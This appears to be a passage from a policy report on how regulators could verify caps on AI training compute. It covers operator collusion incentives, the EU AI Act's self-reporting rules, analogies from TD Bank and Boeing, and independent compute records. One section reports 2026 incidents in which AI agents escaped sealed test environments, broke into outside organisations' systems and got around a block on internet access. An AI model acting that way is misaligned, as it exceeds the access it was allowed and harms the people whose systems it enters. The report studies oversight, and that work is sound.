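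If the operator reports the breach, the developer is fined $10 billion and the operator loses $2.7 billion as a shareholder. The $1 billion reward reduces that loss to $1.7 billion. If the operator stays silent, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the same $2.7 billion and paying its own $2 billion fine, an average loss of $1.41 billion. Because silence costs the operator less, the developer can expect it and break the cap deliberately without asking the operator for anything, so investigators will find no secret agreement.

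With these figures, staying silent is cheaper for the operator once it owns about 23 per cent of the developer. At 14 per cent, roughly Google's reported stake in Anthropic, the operator would need a side payment of $0.62 billion to stay silent. An operator with no shares would need $1.6 billion.

A linked operator without a large stake may also have a low k, because two companies that have done business for years can hide a favour in the terms of their next contract. In the worked example, k only has to fall from $0.5 billion to below $0.4 billion for collusion to pay. Heim and colleagues' claim therefore holds for linked operators too, and most clearly for large shareholders.

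### Independent operators can look away too

Independence is a weaker safeguard because an operator that reports a developer could lose the developer's business. If L is the profit the operator would lose, reporting is worth only W − L. In the worked example, collusion between the separate companies fell $0.1 billion short of being worthwhile, so they would collude if L were more than that. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing could easily bring its operator a larger profit.

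Garages that test cars for pollution face a similar choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied about 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. The state licenses private businesses to do the tests, and most of them also repair cars. The paper uses Tirole's three levels, with the state as principal, the garage as supervisor and the car owner as agent. The garage's hidden reward for a false pass is the owner's future business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

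Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. According to Bennett and colleagues, differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the pattern. Competition had a larger effect where the results were easiest to manipulate. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient. New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

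Earlier studies they cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. So a supervisor that owns no part of the agent can still misreport on a large scale when customers choose their inspector.

The comparison with datacenters is loose. New York's garages often could not compete on price, and Bennett and colleagues expect competition to encourage more cheating when businesses can't. Cloud companies can offer discounts instead of cheating. A driver can also try another garage the same day, while a developer would struggle to move a frontier training run. But under a strict cap, or when chips are plentiful, developers have more choice of datacenter, so operators face more pressure to cheat to win their business.

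Long contracts might protect an independent operator from a developer's threats to leave, as loyal customers seem to have protected some garages. But by Tirole's argument, long relationships may also make side deals easier to keep. A regulator might avoid both problems by making it hard for a developer to leave during a training run but requiring it to change operators between runs.

### TD Bank and the duty to look

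Egan and Heim modelled their scheme for cloud providers on the kind of customer checks that banks do. TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, failed badly at these checks. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to launder money, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

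TD Bank's executives wanted to save money, and nothing in the case suggests that the bank owned any part of the launderers' businesses. The executives kept the bank's budget flat from year to year while its profits and risks grew, and the bank put off improvements to its monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. It also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers.

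The bribes were cheap. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 and moved over $470 million through the bank, or about 12 cents in gifts for every $1,000. The network only had to bribe the staff who handled its deposits. In a datacenter, a developer might likewise only need help from the few people who prepare the usage reports.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal not to monitor at all. TD Bank's employees misreported when they left the name of the person making the deposits out of required reports. The bank as a whole mostly failed to monitor, although it did so to save money and please customers, not because the launderers had paid it to.

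An operator could do the same by never installing the tools that would show a run exceeding the cap. It could then truthfully tell the regulator that it had seen no breach. The law should therefore require operators to measure how much computation each customer uses and to report any breach they find.

TD Bank's internal auditors and its federal regulators repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, but the bank changed little between 2014 and 2022. Early warnings did not deter it because serious punishment was slow to follow, so p in the model has to mean the chance of being both detected and punished. The penalties eventually came to over $3 billion, according to JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024), and the bank had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

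The emissions tests and the TD Bank case weaken the assumption that an independent operator will report honestly. They do not show that common ownership is harmless, because neither compares independent supervisors with companies that supervise themselves. An independent operator also gives the regulator a second company to question.

### Whether a large company has more to lose

Big companies that run their own datacenters could argue that they are safer than a small developer renting chips from a small operator, because they have more to lose. A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the operator in the worked example has just $0.5 billion. It could then pay only that much of its $2 billion fine, so the expected cost of collusion falls from $4.6 billion to $4.15 billion. This is less than the $4.5 billion gain, so the two companies would collude. Kofman and Lawarree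 similarly find that auditors are useful only when the manager's liability is high.

A company like Google or Microsoft could pay far more than $12 billion. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, a fine of $17 billion would deter it from a breach worth $5 billion. It also has other customers and government contracts to protect. The regulator might find it easier to hold such a company liable, because the company could not blame a separate operator for a false report or claim that a supplier had misled it.

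However, the regulator has to be willing to impose such a fine, and it may hesitate if the government relies on the company's services. A company's size also doesn't make detection more likely. If the company's control of the logs cuts the chance of detection from 30 to 10 per cent, the necessary fine rises to $50 billion, and it would have to be higher still if the breach were worth more to a larger company. The argument from size therefore supports setting fines in proportion to a company's wealth, but not giving its reports less scrutiny.

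A better argument is that a company is made up of many people, so managers who want to hide a breach have to keep engineers, finance staff and datacenter workers quiet. This restores some of the k that the model removed. Tirole's three levels can also exist inside a company, with the staff who keep the logs supervising the training team.

But Tirole cites studies of French state organisations in which foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little, partly because this avoided conflict in the workshop. AI company employees may have another reason to stay quiet if they own shares whose value depends on the next model. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* adds that where people can collude easily, internal controls can leave an organisation and its employees worse off overall, even though output improves. A compliance team inside the developer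 helps the regulator only if its members would lose little by speaking up.

### When the host state joins in

Under a national law, the government is the principal and usually wants to know the truth. Under an international agreement, the other member states want the truth about the company, and they may depend on its government to check. That government becomes a supervisor, and it may want the company to succeed for the sake of jobs, tax revenue or military strength. Tirole lists voters, their government and a public or regulated company as one of his three-level structures, and notes that regulators can become too sympathetic to the industry they oversee.

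A government that joins the deal also takes away the main deterrent. It can promise not to collect the fines, and if it does collect them, the money only moves from one partner to another. The reward for reporting is no threat either, because the same government would have to pay it. The only penalty left is whatever other states can impose. Let G be the value of the run to the government, q the chance that other states discover and punish the breach, and S the cost of their sanctions to the government and the company together. Shielding the company then pays when:

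V + G > q × S

Suppose, again with invented figures, that V and G are each $5 billion and q is 10 per cent. The sanctions then have to cost more than $100 billion to deter them. If the government sees the run as decisive for its security, G could be so large that no realistic sanction would be enough.

A government can undermine an agreement without lying. Heim and colleagues warn that states that doubt the risks of AI might offer looser rules to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. Local officials could do something similar within a country if a large datacenter supports their area's economy.

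Heim and colleagues suggest letting only countries with adequate oversight buy the most advanced chips. This would raise S without requiring other states to collect a fine. The approach works only while the United States and its partners lead in making those chips, and a country that can produce its own would lose less from being denied them. Foreign inspectors, like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would raise q because governments would not have to rely entirely on each other's reports.

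### Rivals as informers

A company that obeys the cap loses out when a competitor secretly breaks it, so it has a reason to report the breach even without a reward. Bennett and colleagues advise law-abiding firms to watch their rivals when government monitoring is weak. AI companies are well placed to do this because they hire each other's former staff, buy from the same chip suppliers and test each other's models closely. If a model performed much better than its declared training computation could explain, competitors would notice, although its developer might have found a more efficient training method.

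Even if each rival has only a small chance of exposing a breach, several rivals together can noticeably raise the chance that it is caught. Suppose a self-operated developer has five rivals, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovering a breach and proving it to the regulator. If the regulator alone has a 30 per cent chance of catching the breach, the combined chance is about 46 per cent, which is enough to deter the single company in the worked example. If the regulator has only a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 30 per cent, and the company still breaks the cap.

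Competition can also make a breach more valuable, because a company that falls behind may lose its customers and investors. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fierce competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers. Some rivals might copy a breach instead of reporting it, and would then have their own reason to avoid an investigation. Others do business with the company they would have to report, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. A regulator should take tips from rivals but check them against other evidence, since a company could falsely accuse a competitor to delay its model.

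## Judging how far a developer's own report can be trusted

When a developer trains on its own cluster, a regulator will usually have to start from the FLOP total the developer reports. The EU's law doesn't cap training runs, but the EU already collects these totals, so it provides a practical example of self-reporting. The events of 2026 also give some idea of how quickly AI companies find and report their own failures.

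### What the EU asks developers to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*).

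Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts, since by then it has already decided how many chips to set aside. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep tracking its usage in case the total rises. A notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. Providers send it through a secure platform. The platform protects the document's confidentiality and authenticity, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but it cannot show whether the estimate is right.

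Providers may choose their method, and the guidelines describe two. One is the calculation from chips, time and speed given earlier. The other starts from the model itself:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, would take about 0.84 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running for ten days, as in the earlier example, perform about 0.86 × 10^24, so the figures of a developer that declared both would be consistent. A regulator should ask for both calculations because they will expose careless mistakes, though they will not expose a developer that picks false inputs to match.

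A single assumption can double an estimate of training compute. In one of its worked examples, the Commission estimates the compute for a model whose published description reports 370,000 hours on H100s. It assumes that the chips ran at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But 989 trillion is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. If the developer had trained in 8-bit at half of that higher peak, the same hours would come to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's proposed cap. The regulator therefore needs a report to give the number format as well as the chips and hours.

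The guidelines also accept any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is reasonable for a threshold that triggers paperwork, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could honestly report 0.9 × 10^24 when the true total was 1.17 × 10^24. Only a report below about 0.77 × 10^24 would show that the run had stayed under the cap.

Finally, providers need not count evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, or exploratory research that only teaches their staff better methods. When a new model learns from a parent model, a technique called distillation, they also need not count the parent's training. Suppose a cluster performs 3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, and its owner attributes 0.8 × 10^24 to a new model and the rest to experiments and evaluations. Records of chip activity might confirm the total, but the amount attributed to the new model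 depends on how the company labelled its own work.

### What the Commission can do with a report

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The guidelines' list of powers does not include entering a datacenter. The Commission could ask for usage logs, but it would get them from the company whose report it was checking. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider, but only if it learns that the model exists.

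The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were headed "Simple request for information", so calling them binding, as is sometimes done, may be too strong. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that a company that ignores a request risks a fine only after the Commission has sent another. Lying is riskier than not answering. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

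The Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Neither Euractiv nor Mondaq mentions any question about training computation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups. The groups point out that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computation.

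### What outsiders can check now

Outsiders can estimate a run's size if the developer publishes enough about the model. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters, because the weights are public, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's report for the number of tokens.

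For closed models, whose developers publish neither number, researchers have to estimate training computation from chip purchases, company statements and performance. Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. It also judged that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than the older GPT-4.5, so a newer and better model does not always come from a larger training run. There may be no comparable estimate for any closed model released in 2026. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 is for leading models in general, not for any specific one.

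Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction would expose a developer that declared 10^24 FLOP and used 10^26, though it would miss one that used twice what it declared.

Regulators can't count on better access than this. In May 2026, before the Commission's powers took effect, it had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. The Commission can now insist on evaluating a model, but an evaluation measures what the model can do, which is only loosely related to the FLOP used to train it.

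### How quickly companies reported their own failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* says they found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own technical report says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

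Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's incident. It found three cases, in tests going back to April, in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In a further case, an OpenAI agent had been active on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
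|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | June | August | September |

In all three cases, the developer did not know at the time what its own models were doing. Anthropic took up to three months to notice, but told the public less than two weeks after it had looked. OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare incident and disclosed it the following month.

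Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission receives incident reports but lacks the full picture because companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

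None of these incidents involved a limit on computation, so we can't infer from them whether a company would lie about one. They do show that an honest company can still report late because it hasn't looked. That is less likely with a frontier training run, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks and needs a budget. It is more likely under a strict cap, which a thousand H100s could break within weeks. For a company with a million H100s, that is only 0.1 per cent of its chips, so one research team could pass the cap without the compliance staff noticing, unless the company automatically adds up the computation that goes into each model.

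In the Hugging Face case, the victim also had its own records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and it had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew the cause. A training run that exceeds the limit in the developer's own datacenter doesn't break into anyone else's systems, so no victim will report it.

The table can include only incidents that somebody disclosed, so it doesn't show how many others there were or how honest the companies are. Both companies disclosed things that damaged their reputations, which counts in their favour.

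There is also a dispute about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it largely exempts models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts the exemption but argues that it ends once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A run cap should avoid this dispute by applying from the first day of training, whether or not the developer ever sells the model.

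### Pauses that companies declared themselves

Both companies also said they had stopped some of their training. These pauses are the closest thing in 2026 to a training limit at a frontier developer, although the companies chose the terms themselves.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. According to the Associated Press, the company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Improving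 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

If the pauses happened as described, they were expensive, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have got it for less. But an outsider could not confirm them from the announcements. OpenAI decided which models were its "most capable", and Anthropic decided which training was "higher-risk". The chips may also have been used as much as before, since a developer can move them to other research or to serving customers. A regulator would have needed records of individual jobs to tell whether the training had paused.

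Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic made the change openly, and there is a serious argument for it, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change shows that a company can stay in compliance with its own rules by rewriting them. Under a legal cap, the developer would report against a limit that it couldn't change and that also applied to its competitors.

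### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have had decades to work out how to rely on the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new aircraft design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings on its behalf.

The FAA let some Boeing employees check test results and analyses against the regulations and approve them in the FAA's name. Boeing paid their salaries. Until 2009, the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. It then gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let Boeing select and manage them itself. There were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw their work. The FAA decided which parts of a certification to keep for itself, and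 it could hand over more as it became comfortable with a design.

The 737 MAX had new flight software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

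The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

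The committee also found that Boeing had not shared important results with the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA did know about this result.

Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee Boeing selects and to give these employees advisers at the agency. The law also banned managers from interfering with their work, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and limited delegation of new and critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions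 behind them.

These changes helped, but the employees still worked for Boeing. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this job, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. A similar arrangement would suit a run cap well, because a regulator that calculated the total itself for every other run could see whether the developer's figures were consistently lower than its own.

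The comparison with Boeing has limits. Certifying an aircraft takes thousands of judgements about design, while a training run's size is a single quantity, so a regulator has less to misunderstand. But Boeing's employees had a formal duty to the FAA, and an engineer who prepares a compute report for an AI company would have no such duty unless the law created one. A crash also leads to an investigation, which may reveal what the company left out of its reports. A training run that breaks the cap causes no accident by itself, so a false report could go undetected for years.

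### What self-reports are good for

Checking training limits would be slower and harder without self-reports, though some people take Boeing's case to show that regulators should never rely on companies. The developer knows how fast its chips actually ran, how often a run crashed and restarted, and which jobs fed into which model. An inspector starting from raw logs might need weeks to work this out, and would probably have to ask the developer's engineers anyway.

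Self-reports are also the only source of information about a training run before it begins, because chip logs record only the computation a company has already used. Pre-approval would be impossible without self-reports. Developers already calculate a run's planned computation for their own purposes, so reporting it takes little extra work.

A developer's own report also helps protect secrets, because a regulator that receives a FLOP total and a description of the method learns much less about a model than one that receives the training code. The EU has a legal duty to keep what providers submit confidential, but each additional copy of sensitive material gives thieves another chance to steal it. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect the access to frontier models it was discussing, its spokesman gave no specifics.

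A company can also be held liable for a false self-report. A regulator that finds an oversized run can then pursue the developer for signing a false figure as well as for breaking the cap, and the false statement may be easier to prove. In the United States, even public claims carry some risk, because the FTC can sue over deceptive ones. In October it demanded internal safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to question executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

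Liability did not prevent the failures at Boeing, and as with TD Bank, serious punishment was slow to come. In January 2021, more than two years after the first crash, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors later accused the company of breaching the settlement, but then asked a judge to drop the case, which he did in November 2025.

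### When to accept a self-report as a starting point

To accept a report as a starting point means letting the run go ahead on the developer's figure while keeping the right to check it. A regulator could reasonably do this for a self-operated cluster if the report meets six conditions:

1. **The regulator sets the counting rules.** They should cover which work counts towards a model, which number format the chips used and how to treat parent models. The developer should list the computation it left out and explain why.
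2. **The report shows its inputs.** These include the chips, hours, speed, parameters and tokens, so that the regulator can do both calculations itself.
3. **The developer files before the run and updates during it.** A total that arrives only at the end is easier to adjust, and by then the model exists.
4. **The total stays below the cap even if the estimate is wrong by its full stated margin.** At 30 per cent, this means 0.77 × 10^24 FLOP for a cap of 10^24. A developer that wants to go closer has to measure more precisely.
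5. **The developer keeps the underlying logs, and the regulator can get them at short notice.** At least one of the inputs should also appear in a record that the developer does not control. If none does, the regulator has only the developer's word, however detailed the report is.
6. **A named executive signs the report, and the engineers who prepared it can speak to the regulator directly.** After Boeing, it would be unwise to let their managers alone decide their pay or whether they keep their jobs.

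The regulator should check a report more closely when a smaller lie would be enough to hide a breach. Suppose two companies with their own clusters meet all six conditions, and both have measured precisely enough to report a margin of 5 per cent. One declares a run of 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would be in breach only if it were using more than three times that amount, and even a rough outside estimate has a fair chance of exposing that. The regulator could accept the figure and include the company in random checks. The other declares 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP. It would be in breach if the true total were 6 per cent higher, so the regulator should check the figure against other records while the run is still going.

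## Checking compute totals against records the operator does not control

To check a developer's total, a regulator needs figures that the developer didn't produce. When the developer operates its own cluster, no other company has a record of the run itself. The regulator can instead work out how much the whole cluster could have computed, subtract the work it can confirm, and see whether the remainder is enough for an illegal run.

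### From chips and hours to a total

A compute total is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that peak they reached and the time they ran. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate this total. A theoretical estimate uses the number of chips a customer had, how long it had them and an assumed speed, and requires only billing data. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines, such as counters that record how busy each chip was. The theoretical estimate is easier to make and gives a ceiling if the assumed speed is high enough. The empirical estimate is closer to what the chips did, but it doesn't show which model the work was for.

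Heim and colleagues illustrate the theoretical method with the American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, they say, if the chips ran at 34 per cent of their peak. They don't state the peak. With 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the 16-bit peak that the European Commission uses, the total comes out higher:

60,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

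At that rate the developer would pass the threshold after about 57 days. The difference hardly matters for their purpose of showing that very few customers could train at this scale, but under a cap, a 60 per cent difference could decide whether a run was legal. The regulator should therefore publish the peak speed it will use for each type of chip and each number format.

### How large a remainder the cap allows

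Suppose a developer owns a cluster of 200,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. The cluster performs about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP a second. It would reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 3.5 hours, and 1 per cent of it, or 2,000 chips, would do so in about 15 days. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, 5 per cent of the cluster would need about 290 days.

In 90 days the cluster can perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what share of that compute a complete run at the cap would use.

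| Cap | Share of 90 days' work | Share of a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.16 per cent | 0.04 per cent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 per cent | 4 per cent |

A lower cap therefore requires a smaller unexplained remainder. Dean and Larsen hope that auditing could keep the error in company logs at around 6 per cent. On this cluster, an error of that size would come to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is a little over a third of a run at the highest cap in the table, but 37 runs at the lowest.

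The regulator also can't assume that the unexplained chips ran at the same speed as the others. At half their 8-bit peak, the rate used in MIRI's figures, they would run 2.5 times as fast. The share of chips needed to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would then fall to 6.5 per cent, and the share needed to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 0.065 per cent.

Small remainders also add up. If 0.1 per cent of the work went unexplained each quarter, each remainder would be below the table's limit, but two together would be enough for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator should carry each remainder forward until the developer explains it.

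A small amount of unexplained work can push a run over the cap if the run is already close to it. The developer in the previous section that declared 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP was 0.05 × 10^24 FLOP below the cap, and this cluster performs that much in about ten minutes.

### What belongs to one run

To account for a chip-hour (one chip working for one hour), the developer has to assign it to a model or to another permitted use. This requires rules on what counts as one training run, because developers stop, restart and refine their training many times, so a run spans many jobs. The simplest rule is to keep one running total for each model, starting with pre-training and adding every later round of training.

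The compute total for a model built from an earlier one should include the earlier model's total. Otherwise a company could build a model of any size in stages that were each legal on their own. Models that were already above the cap when it took effect need a separate limit on further training, like the one for post-training in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

Post-training also includes work that doesn't adjust any weights. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which can take a lot of computation. A rule that counted only weight adjustments would miss this work, and the gap would grow as developers did more reinforcement learning.

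Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises a similar problem. The formula for training uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This covers a forward pass, which produces the model's output, and a backward pass, which is used to adjust the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Writing text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

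The model with 20 billion parameters in the previous section took 0.84 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 7 trillion tokens. If a model with 100 billion parameters had generated one trillion of those tokens, that would have taken another 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the total to 1.04 × 10^24, just above MIRI's cap. If several models are trained on the same synthetic text, the regulator could add all the compute used to generate it to each model's total. This counts some compute more than once, but it avoids arguments about how to divide it.

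It is harder to decide whether to also count the compute used to train the model that wrote the text. The EU does not count it. Counting it would stop a developer from passing a very large model's abilities on to a small one, but it would also put a university over the cap if it trained a small model on text from a public model above the cap.

The total should also include the compute used to train the model at every site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a company or state breaking a ban on large runs would do so covertly, for instance by spreading the training over many sites. They mention sites with about 5,000 chips. At the speeds used here, 5,000 H100s would take about six days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 19 months to reach 10^26. Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, and Heim and colleagues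 note that cloud companies already measure the traffic into and out of their clusters. A regulator could ask for records of this traffic if it suspects that two declared runs are parts of the same run.

The developer still has to include in its accounts the chip-hours spent on evaluations and other work that doesn't count towards any model. Any chip-hours it doesn't report become part of the unexplained remainder.

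### Who could alter each record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier has to confirm that the developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, it has to confirm that the known datacenters did nothing else, and that no datacenters or large stocks of chips are hidden. No single record in the table below is enough for all four tasks, and the records differ in who could falsify them.

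| Record | Who could alter it | What it can prove | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs and bills | The operator | Which jobs used which chips, and for how long | In use now | In a self-operated cluster, the developer writes them |
| Chip sales and serial numbers | The chip-maker and resellers | How many chips a company has | Inspectors could start counting at once | Doesn't show what the chips did |
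| Utility power data | The power company | Roughly how busy a site was | In use now | Can't fix a FLOP total |
| Sealed meters and network monitors | Nobody at the operator, if the seals hold | Whether chips were training or exchanging data | Tests on single chips and in simulation | No published test on a large cluster |
| Re-running declared work | The operator supplies the inputs, but the verifier gets its own result | That the declared work really took place | Needs research and a secure cluster | Misses undeclared work |
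| Tamper-resistant hardware | Whoever designs or makes the chip, or breaks its security | What each chip ran | Parts exist, but most need years of work | Has to withstand attacks by its own owner |

Heim and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible for customers who rent chips to alter billing data, but a developer with its own cluster can edit its logs. The regulator can make this harder by taking a copy of the logs every day. If the developer doesn't want to hand over the details, it can instead submit a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. If the log later produces the same hash, nobody has changed it since that day, though it could have been false from the start.

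### Counting the chips

The number of chips limits how much compute an operator can use, and the regulator can check that number against the chip-maker's sales records. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start right away by visiting datacenters, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A more advanced method would verify each chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This requires better chip security, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

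One proposal is to track chips rather than search for secret datacenters, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a covert site may be hard to find. But Google designs most of its own AI chips, so a regulator inspecting Google would be relying on Google's own sales record. The regulator would have to go to the factories that manufacture the chips instead.

The count also has to be very accurate. A 1 per cent error on the example cluster is 2,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

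### What power data can rule out

Unless a datacenter generates its own power, its electricity bill comes from a company that usually has no reason to lie for the developer. Every calculation takes energy, but the regulator cannot simply convert the bill into FLOP.

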